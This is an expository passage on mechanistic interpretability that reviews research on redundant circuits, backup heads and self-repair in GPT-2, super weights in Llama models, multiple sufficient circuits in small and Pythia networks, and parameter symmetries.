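*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses logic gates to describe how several components send their outputs to a shared receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the result only if all the senders are present. In an OR gate, one sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own amount whether or not the others are present.

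The gates a researcher finds depend on the direction of the test. Both directions use an original prompt and a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with a different name. Noising, the form of activation patching described earlier, puts one value from the corrupted run into a run on the original prompt. Denoising puts one value from the original run into a run on the corrupted prompt.

Noising reveals every sender of an AND gate, because losing any one of them turns the gate off. It reveals no sender of an OR gate, because the others keep the gate on. Denoising does the reverse, because restoring one sender turns on an OR gate but not an AND gate whose other senders are still corrupted. Both methods reveal the senders of an ADDER.

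Chen and colleagues check this on a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER, where the second head outputs 1.5. x is the sum of the two outputs. A gradient-based estimate would use the slopes in the table, which follow from the formulas.

| Gate | Output | Both heads on | One head on | Both off | Slope, both on | Slope just above both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
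| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A gradient-based estimate under noising starts with both heads on, where the OR gate has a slope of zero, so both heads get a score of zero. These scores are correct for removing either head alone, which has no effect. But the estimate evaluates each head only with the other in place, so it doesn't measure the effect of a head when the other is missing.

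When either of two heads can keep a gate on by itself, a greedy search keeps only one of them. Removing the first head doesn't change the output, so the search leaves it out. Removing the second head as well would turn the gate off, so the search keeps it. Learned masks, which are trained to switch off connections gradually while preserving the output, also keep one head, because removing both would change the output and a penalty on size discourages keeping both. Each method finds only half of the gate, and which half depends on the order of the search or the starting values of the masks.

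Whether two units form an ADDER or an OR gate depends partly on the measure and the threshold. The two identical units form an exact ADDER if we measure z, because each adds 3 regardless of the other. They form an OR gate if we measure only whether the right answer is the more probable one. If we measure the loss, they are in between. Noising one unit raises the loss by 0.046, and denoising one lowers it by 0.644, about 14 times as much. A search that keeps components with an effect above a threshold would treat the pair as an OR gate if the threshold were 0.1 and as an ADDER if it were 0.01.

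The claim about gradients also holds only roughly for this pair. Under noising, the gradient estimate for each unit is 0.0074, 16 per cent of the true effect of removing that unit and about 1 per cent of the effect of removing both. Under denoising, the estimate is 1.5, more than twice the true effect of 0.644. Ranking units by their denoising estimates would identify both units but exaggerate their importance.

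Chen and colleagues sorted the connections in GPT-2 small on the name task, IOI, by running a noising search and a denoising search. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections to the same receiver. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little, and for ADDER gates the second removal added substantially to the damage. The weak effect of removing one OR connection was nearly guaranteed, because the noising search had already excluded these connections for having little effect. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more, some ADDER connections are labelled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore have both searches keep the same number of connections, though they chose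 this rule by convention and did not derive it from measurements.

The most useful result is that AND gates mostly join heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always join heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads, which detect that a word has occurred before and look up what followed it, feed the same later head through an OR gate. For this task, then, training seems to have formed more induction heads than that later head needs at any one time.

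### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers had noticed this kind of redundancy earlier. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Eight more heads, called backup name movers, do much of this copying if a researcher removes those three. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect; the general term for such compensation is self-repair.

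Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the repair in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact network, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 2.57. After they removed the three name movers, the margin was still 2.29, and the backup heads' direct contribution to the margin had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. A researcher who judged the name movers by the 0.28 fall in the margin would conclude that they hardly matter.

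The backup heads are even harder to find by testing the intact network. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation and gradient there as an irrelevant component. Removing either has no effect, so no score built from these quantities can tell them apart. The difference appears only after the primary components are removed.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures the effect of removing each head twice, once with the primary heads present and once without them. If S is the set of primary heads, u is the candidate and z_M is the list of logits after removing a set M, the score is

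E(z_S − z_(S and u)) − E(z_0 − z_u),

where z_0 is the list of logits with nothing removed, and E measures the size of a change in the logits, weighted by how much it would alter the output probabilities. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. A head that starts to matter when S is gone gets a high score.

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The best score computed from the intact network alone reached 66.5 per cent. A gradient-based estimate computed both with and without the name movers reached 93.8 per cent, so gradients can find the backups if they are also computed after the name movers are removed. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar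 damage at similar depth, gave only about 40 per cent, which indicates that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular rather than to damage in general.

To check that the heads produce the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held other heads at their normal outputs so they couldn't respond to the removal. Holding the eight documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Holding the eight highest-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90, and holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a spread of 0.37.

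The evidence is much weaker outside this circuit. Across twelve tests with other groups of heads and other prompts, the rank correlation between the score and the measured repair averaged only 0.123, although it was positive in eleven. In each of eight other language models, the induction heads that the method picked completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they outperformed the model's next strongest induction heads in only five.

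The method would also give the two identical units a score of zero, because each adds 3 to z whether or not the other is present. It detects components that change what they do when another is missing, but misses copies whose contributions add up to more than the answer requires. A researcher looking for every kind of redundancy needs to measure the loss as well as the logits.

### Standing opposition instead of repair

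A component can appear to compensate for the removal of another even if it isn't a backup that becomes active only when the other fails. Suppose a head adds 4 to the margin and a later component always subtracts a quarter of what the head adds, so the margin is 3. Removing the head also removes the later component's −1, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 4. The later component seems to have made up for part of the loss, but it has followed the same rule throughout. Removing it from the intact network would raise the margin to 4, whereas removing a dormant backup would change nothing.

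Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like self-repair is standing opposition of this kind. They call the opposing components counterweights. To find them, they vary the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting the component that carries it. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that are otherwise identical, and ask a model for a verdict. If a neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on the other, they set it to

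(a + a′)/2 − (λ/2)(a′ − a).

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has its value from the opposite statement. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint of the two, which carries no information about which statement is in the prompt. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average also corresponds to some value of λ, but that value varies from prompt to prompt and the researcher doesn't choose it.

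In each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried between 52.7 and 56.6 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied these core neurons and measured how much each of 81 later directions (single neurons, or fixed combinations of them) contributed to the right verdict. They fitted a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution when the core carries no signal and γ is the dependence on the core. For one neuron in Gemma 2, on true statements, own is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. The line gives a contribution of −1.06 in the normal model, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 with the core reversed. The neuron opposes the right verdict in the intact model and supports it once the core gives the wrong signal.

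Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which makes them counterweights, and the other 16 reinforced the core. These proportions don't describe the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The fitted lines accounted for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation in responses at two intermediate strengths not used in the fit. Joining the neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted these responses better, with about a quarter of the squared error. The evidence therefore favours a gradual response over one that begins only at some threshold, but it doesn't establish that the response is a straight line.

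Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the name circuit in GPT-2 small, varying two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.886, belonged to a head that earlier work had identified as suppressing whatever word the model is about to predict. The next steepest was −0.127, for a backup name mover.

The two accounts of this circuit conflict less than their titles suggest. Gong and colleagues also found a gradual response, with the backup heads contributing more as more name movers were removed. Their figure of 0.57 for the intact network means that the documented backups, as a group, were already contributing to the right answer. A negative slope means that a head contributes less as the name movers' signal gets stronger, not that it works against the right answer in normal use. "Standing opposition" fits the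 suppressing head well. For most of the backup heads, the measurements support a weaker description, that they always contribute to the right answer and contribute more when the name movers' signal is weak.

A backup can replace a missing component, so its presence makes that component less necessary. A counterweight can't replace the component and only makes the drop after its removal smaller than the component's own contribution. Removing a counterweight improves the answer on the prompts tested, but the counterweight can still be useful, because a head that moderates strong predictions can lower the average loss on text where several next words are plausible. The experiments with doses cover true-or-false verdicts and one name task, so it is still unknown how often backups or counterweights account for self-repair elsewhere.

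### A single weight that the network can't lose

Some parameters seem to have no backup. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, destroys its ability to generate text. For comparison, they kept this "super weight" and removed the 7,000 other weights with the largest values. Perplexity, a standard measure of error in language models, is e raised to the average cross-entropy, so the last column gives the same result in terms of the training loss.

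| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 5.67 | 1.74 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2 | 6.08 | 1.81 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1 | 1,211 | 7.10 |
| Super weight removed, its large activation restored | 50.1 | 721 | 6.58 |

The weight is early in the network, in the part of layer 2 that writes to the residual stream. It multiplies an already large activation, producing a very large value in one position of the residual stream. Later layers pass this value on unchanged, whatever the prompt. Removing the weight shrinks the value by 75 per cent. Restoring the value without the weight recovers only about 43 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in some other way. Without it, the network favours common function words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact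 model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. When the weight is removed, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the network needs the weight, but Yu and colleagues' list of models counts against the literal claim that language modelling requires such a weight. Llama-7B has one super weight in layer 2, Llama 2 7B has one in layer 1, and the smaller Phi-3-mini has six across two layers. Reordering neurons can't explain these differences, because it changes a weight's position within a layer but not which layer it is in or how many such weights there are. The task could still require something more abstract, such as a large constant value that later layers can rely on, which different networks produce in different ways.

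If a network needs a super weight because it supplies a constant, a network with another source for that constant might not need one. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that described the large activations as fixed offsets, or bias terms, and proposed a learnable bias in attention to reduce them. Gated attention, which multiplies the output of attention by a learned factor, might also reduce them. A smaller activation would not be enough to show that the network no longer needs a super weight, because restoring the activation in Llama-7B repaired little of the damage from removing the weight. The direct test is to train a network with the new design, remove the weights most likely to be super weights and see whether it still works.

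Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, ran that kind of removal test on mixture-of-experts models, which have a different design change: a router sends each word to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Wesel found candidate super weights in all four models he examined, but only one, Qwen3-MoE, stopped producing coherent text when he set its candidates to zero. Its three super weights were in three experts that had already attracted attention. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had reported that a very small number of experts are pivotal in many models of this kind.

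Wesel suggests that most of these models spread the work more evenly because training penalises uneven use of the experts, and that Qwen3-MoE applies the penalty more loosely. He didn't train any models to test this. The experiment was small, and large activations remained in the other three models after he removed the candidates, so a critical weight may exist in a part he didn't search. Still, if the result holds, a language model can work well without a critical weight in the places where Yu and colleagues found theirs.

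In a later replication, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised the perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. In OLMo-7B, the perplexity rose about as much, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, because a model that can no longer generate coherent text may still rank four given answers fairly well.

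In five other models, removing the selected weights had no measurable effect, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they selected those weights by size alone, and the comparison with 7,000 other large weights in Llama-7B had already shown that size is a poor guide. The five models may therefore still have super weights elsewhere.

### Training again without the important weights

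Removing a super weight makes a network collapse, but this doesn't show whether the network could recover if the remaining parameters were trained further. Gradient descent might rebuild the large activation from other weights within a few hundred steps, or it might get stuck, as it did in the network whose only other unit was switched off. Finding out requires setting the weight to zero, keeping it there and training the rest.

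Ordinary pruning studies start with the weights that matter least. Subramanian and colleagues cite Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), who found that 30 to 50 per cent of the weights in pretrained transformers can be removed without any retraining. The finished network can lose any or all of those weights and still perform acceptably by the study's standard, so they fail even the weakest test of necessity.

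Subramanian and colleagues ran roughly the reverse of a retraining test. They trained only the most prominent weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and held everything else fixed. In OLMo-1B, accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 60.65 per cent to about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy to 64.18 per cent, though they ran this comparison with only one seed. A weight can therefore be indispensable at its current value and still be a bad choice for training. The gradient indicated that each small step would lower the loss, and the training loss did fall, but the changes ruined the model's performance on other text.

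Subramanian and colleagues came closest to a retraining test with LoRA, a method of further training that uses little compute. LoRA keeps the original weights W fixed, learns two small matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W. They trained a LoRA update, found the 1,000 positions where it had changed the weights most, and trained again with those positions frozen. If the largest changes were necessary, the second run should have done worse.

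In OLMo-1B, freezing the positions that one training run had changed most did not lower average accuracy in the next run. Over three seeds, it was 62.72 per cent without freezing and 62.77 per cent with it. The next run did not need those positions because it could get a similar improvement by changing others. But the improvement was small, about two percentage points over the original model.

The corresponding test on OLMo-7B is less informative. The original model scored 73.3 per cent, and further training lowered its accuracy to 65.07 per cent without freezing and 64.09 per cent with it. Both versions of the training made the model worse, so their similar scores are little evidence that the frozen positions were replaceable. The experiment also tested only changes made during a short period of extra training. The weights from the original training, including the super weights, stayed in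 place throughout.

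## Several sufficient circuits in one trained network

The last step of the argument from training to mechanism assumes that analysing a trained network yields only one explanation. We can test this by counting the explanations of a single trained network that pass the field's own tests. These explanations can differ on where the circuit is, if different parts of the network can each reproduce the behaviour, or on what it computes, if the same neurons fit several procedures. Two circuits with different connections may still carry out the same mechanism, so there may be fewer mechanisms than circuits.

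### Every circuit in a small XOR network

Méloux and colleagues used a network small enough that they could test every subnetwork. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, with 18 connections in total, and it computes XOR perfectly. They ran each subnetwork by itself on XOR test data and found 85 perfect circuits, meaning subnetworks that always gave the same answer as the full network.

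They then searched for every computation each perfect circuit could be performing. They started from the inputs, which are already true or false, and moved forward one layer at a time. At each neuron, they took the activation for every combination of truth values in the neurons that feed it and looked for a boundary between high and low activations. Counting the neuron as true above the boundary and false below it makes it a logic gate. When no boundary worked, they dropped that reading of the circuit, and when several worked, they pursued the reading each one gave. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

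One neuron can fit several logic gates because its activation is a number, while a gate's output is only true or false. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 when neither input is true, 1 when one is true and 0 when both are. If we count outputs above 1.5 as true, the neuron is a "neither" gate, and if we count outputs above 0.5 as true, it is a "not both" gate. The choice of threshold affects which gates the later neurons can be, so the number of possible interpretations multiplies from layer to layer.

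### Starting from an algorithm

Researchers can also start with a proposed procedure and look for neurons that hold its intermediate results. For example, the procedure might be "at least one input is true, and not both". To test whether a neuron holds "at least one", they run the network on (true, false), copy the neuron's activation, and put it into a run on (false, false). In the procedure, changing "at least one" to true would change the answer to yes, because "not both" was already true. If the neuron holds that result, the network should also answer yes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such input pairs on which the network and the procedure agree.

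Méloux and colleagues tested two procedures on their XOR network and found neurons that matched each one perfectly. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings across the two procedures. Each mapping is a placement of the intermediate results that agreed on every pair and was not included in any broader placement. These tests intervene on the intact network, so they are better evidence about what it does than running a fragment by itself.

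As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because for these larger comparisons the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30 per cent of the network.

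Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate. With three neurons in each hidden layer, this number fell significantly as the number of gates increased from one to four, then levelled off. This fits the idea that spare capacity produces some of the alternative explanations, since a network trained on more gates has less spare capacity. Training to a loss of 0.00001 or below modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms the search found, but did not significantly change the number of placements per algorithm.

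Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs and five hidden layers, of 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 neurons, too many for a full search. They cut it after the first layer of three neurons and searched only the small end section, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be joined to any circuit in the first section that produces the right intermediate values. The complete first section qualifies, because their definition allows a circuit to include everything, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. However, this argument only guarantees circuits that include the entire first section, which is most of the network.

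### What the counts include

Many of these circuits may be the same smaller circuit with unneeded connections added. Consider a network with two units that can each give the right answer alone and a third that does nothing. Six subsets of the units give the right answer: either useful unit or both, with or without the idle one. Only two of the six are minimal, meaning that they stop working if we remove anything else. In the XOR network, adding different combinations of seven harmless connections to one minimal circuit could produce up to 128 perfect circuits. Méloux and colleagues don't report how many of their 85 circuits are minimal, so the count alone doesn't show that the network contains more than one minimal circuit.

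The number of readings is inflated too. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from a second XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. In half of the 24, the first neuron is a "not both" gate and the second is a "neither" gate, and in the other half the labels are swapped. Both labels are correct for each neuron, because each has the three levels of activation described above. A simpler description is that each neuron's activation indicates how many inputs are true.

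The 24 readings use only six sets of boundaries. Readings with the same boundaries give every neuron the same truth value on all four possible inputs, and differ only in what a gate would output for a combination of values that never occurs. For example, one reading describes the output as "not A" and another as "B and not A", where A and B are the two neurons before it. These gates differ only when A and B are both false, which doesn't happen on any of the four inputs.

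The algorithm search was much more selective. It tried 56 logical formulas for XOR on this second network, and the interventions ruled out 52. The remaining four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair are rewritings of each other. The first pair consists of "at least one, and not both" and "it is not the case that both or neither are true", which the search placed in the same neurons. The second pair adds a redundant check that at least one input is true. None of the four is the alternative procedure that looks for "the first without the second" or "the second without the first". The evidence for several mechanisms in this network is therefore weak, but the evidence for several locations is better, because either of two neurons could hold "at least one" in the first pair.

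XOR is also easy to reproduce by accident. It has four inputs and a yes-or-no answer for each, which allows only 16 truth tables, while 18 connections have 262,144 subsets. Some subsets may give the right four answers even though the full network computes XOR differently. Méloux and colleagues found multiple explanations even in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate. A circuit in a language model has to match probabilities for thousands of words across many prompts, which makes accidental matches less likely, but a larger network also has far more subsets to try.

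Deleting parts of a network can also remove constant signals that the network relies on, and this happens in language models too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, using two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the twelve activations with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them therefore removed a nearly constant signal that the network relies on, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about the particular city. Running a circuit by itself removes all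 such signals from the rest of the network at once. As a result, a circuit that the network uses can fail the test, and a fragment can pass it in a state that the full network never enters.

### Different sets of neurons that change an answer

Yavuz also looked for alternative circuits within small groups of neurons. The prompts were two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from him to the villain, Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of twelve neurons from a run on the simpler question about the main character into a run where the model had answered "Scar", and the preferred answer usually changed to "Simba". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all and keep the minimal ones, which changed the answer and contained no smaller subset that also did.

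| Model | Questions where all twelve neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions with two non-overlapping minimal subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

These results show that a researcher can often change an answer by altering either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons, but not that the original answer has two separate circuits. If disturbing either set is enough to lose "Scar", the model needs both sets in their normal state to produce it, as an AND gate needs all its inputs. The number of alternative sets seems to depend on how close the model already was to changing its answer. There were non-overlapping sets for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, compared with 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls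 this finding exploratory.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Larger models allow a more direct test of whether different circuits do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed a model five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training text, and added a control that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. The rule is the same in every band, so a different circuit for rare words would suggest that the model copies them differently.

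They found the circuits with ACDC, a search that goes through a model's connections one at a time. It replaces the signal on each connection with its value from a corrupted prompt and discards the connection if the output barely changes. They got 75 circuits by running the search three times, with new sequences each time, in each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

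The circuits differed considerably. Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits shared divided by the number that appeared in either. In the largest model, it averaged 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Overlap was reliably higher within a band in all five models, but never by more than 0.032, so repeating the search changed the circuit nearly as much as changing the kind of word did.

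Yet the differences had little effect on performance. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits from a band, but a circuit from one run did as well on another run's sequences as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the connections found for just one band to those common to all five conditions. If the added connections served a special mechanism for that band, they should have helped mainly with its words, but the accuracy gain in the other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain in that band, depending on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization, meaning structural differences that look like specialised mechanisms but don't correspond to differences in what the circuits do.

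The connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Those found in all five recovered 71 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14 per cent in the largest. So in the largest model, the connections common to every circuit need others to form a working circuit, and several alternatives are available. A search that discards connections one at a time will keep some of these and drop others, as it does with the senders of an OR gate, and small differences between prompts can change which ones it keeps.

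Whole circuits were less interchangeable than the paper's title suggests. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. That is plausible, and the gap did not recur consistently in a second task. Still, even if the gap isn't evidence for a different mechanism, a circuit that loses 20 points on slightly different inputs doesn't fully describe the mechanism.

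Another of their measurements limits how different the alternatives can be. When they corrupted a circuit's connections and left all the others intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44 per cent for the other six. A second working circuit that shared no connections with the first should have preserved the behaviour. For this task, the alternatives therefore seem to be variations around shared connections.

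### Why the level of the test matters

Whether these differences show up depends on how strictly we test a circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to fifty later components, and the circuit includes two of those connections. An edge-level test corrupts only the other 48, while a source-level test leaves all fifty intact because the head belongs to the circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level tests.

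The two tests can give opposite results. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions reached an accuracy of only 0.12 in the edge-level test, but scored 0.85 higher in the source-level test. A researcher who used only the source-level test would conclude that these connections were almost a complete circuit, even though most of that performance came from connections that the search had discarded.

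A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads in the last three of the four layers damaged copying but not use of the table, while removing the neurons in those layers damaged use of the table but not copying, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

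The same search and tests then separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is good evidence that the method can detect two mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on stored facts, but weaker evidence that it can do so when both use the same heads in slightly different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues also note that their circuits ignore word positions, so the test could miss two bands that use the same connection at different positions.

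They ran one test that doesn't depend on any circuit, copying the residual stream at the last position from a run with words from one band into a run with words from another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied run at least 94 per cent of the time, and whether the bands matched made almost no difference. But the copying worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a model stores the answer in the same format across bands than that it computes the answer in the same way.

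In the second task, the models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a noun when a nearer noun had the opposite number. The band-specific connections again helped other bands 94 to 99 per cent as much as their own. Only one of the five models had a reliable advantage on the band its circuit came from, and that advantage was 1.9 percentage points.

### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

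Finding the same components in every example of a task does not show that they are the mechanism for that task if they also turn up for every other task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether components recur within a task and across tasks. They used six tasks, including addition, completing names and answering science questions, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

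For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 per cent of units with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples. A circuit counted as consistent if it covered most of the units selected for a typical example, and as specific if removing it lowered accuracy on its own task more than removing the other tasks' circuits did. They tested both large components (attention heads and whole layers of neurons) and individual neurons, using two scoring methods. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the original input, and RelP replaces the gradient with another signal passed backwards through the network.

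| Measure | Large components, EAP-IG | Large components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of an example's units in the task's circuit (%) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Specificity: extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of large components were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Removing one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole layers of neurons. Each of these layers contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same layer but use different parts of it. Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that the addition circuit didn't share with another task's circuit,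 addition lost 95 per cent of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25 per cent.

Removing a circuit of neurons, by contrast, mostly damaged its own task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. The model may use different neurons for different examples, perhaps because each science question draws on different facts. The scores may also be too noisy to identify the same neurons twice. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Gemma 2 was also tested with circuits made of learned features, which are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. These circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so choosing a better unit may not fix the inconsistency.

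This matters for the results on copying, where the circuits consisted of connections between large components. Two such circuits can share a layer but use different neurons inside it, so similar connections don't guarantee the same mechanism, nor do different connections rule it out.

### How much comes from the search

The choice of method can change a circuit more than the choice of task. When Li and Subramani applied both scoring methods to the same task and model, the two circuits of large components overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Both methods favour certain kinds of components whatever the task. In two versions of Gemma 2, for example, the EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of layers of neurons. This kind of disagreement is evidence about the methods, so it doesn't show that the network has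 several mechanisms.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples that define a behaviour with others that have the same meaning can also produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes stability guarantees for circuit searches. A simpler remedy is to repeat the search and keep the connections that appear in most runs. In the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that combining runs this way raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

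*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found under different defensible choices of analysis and concluded that they were not functionally interchangeable. This doesn't contradict the results on copying, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method and its settings fixed for each model and varied only the words. Researchers therefore can't assume that two circuits are interchangeable just because both passed the same test of sufficiency, and need to test each pair.

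There is strong evidence that a network can contain more than one sufficient circuit for the same task. In the Pythia models, circuits that differed in many of their connections performed the same task about equally well. The connections that all of them shared were not enough to perform the task, so the circuits can't differ only in unnecessary connections. It is also well established that repeated searches give different circuits. In the XOR network, more than one description passes the test for consistent logic gates, but many of these descriptions differ only in notation or in cases that never arise.

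There is much less evidence that a single language model contains several independent mechanisms for the same behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are compatible with this but do not demonstrate it. They suggest selectively removing circuits to see whether one still works without the others. Backup heads take over one step when the usual heads are missing, but this meets only a limited version of the test because the rest of the circuit stays in place. Stronger evidence would require two circuits that each work without the other and respond differently when a researcher changes the same intermediate result.

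## Different parameters that compute the same function

The tests of circuits took the trained parameters as given. But two networks with different parameters can give the same output on every possible input. If a part is necessary for what a network computes, it should stay necessary when different parameters compute the same function. Individual weights often fail this condition, and so do some common measures of their importance.

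A symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. Parameters are identifiable from some evidence if only one setting is consistent with it, up to symmetries that we state in advance. The evidence may be just the outputs on the training data or the complete function, which identifies much more.

### Reordering, rescaling and changes of basis

In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the known symmetries. The simplest comes from the fact that hidden units have no built-in order. If a layer computes σ(W₁x) and the next layer multiplies the result by W₂, then

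W₂ σ(W₁x) = (W₂P⁻¹) σ(PW₁x)

for any matrix P that reorders the units. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, and all of them compute the same function.

ReLU units also have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying the input to a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so dividing the output weight by c cancels the change:

v · max(0, wx + b) = (v/c) · max(0, cwx + cb).

Unit A in the three-unit network had an incoming weight of 2 and an output weight of 1. With weights of 20 and 0.1, it would still add 2 to z. Since c can be any positive number, each ReLU unit has infinitely many equivalent settings.

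An attention head has more freedom. It multiplies the vector x_i at the current position by a table of query weights W_Q, multiplies the vector x_j at another position by a table of key weights W_K, and takes the dot product of the results. Apart from a fixed constant, the comparison score is

(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)ᵀ = x_i (W_Q W_Kᵀ) x_jᵀ.

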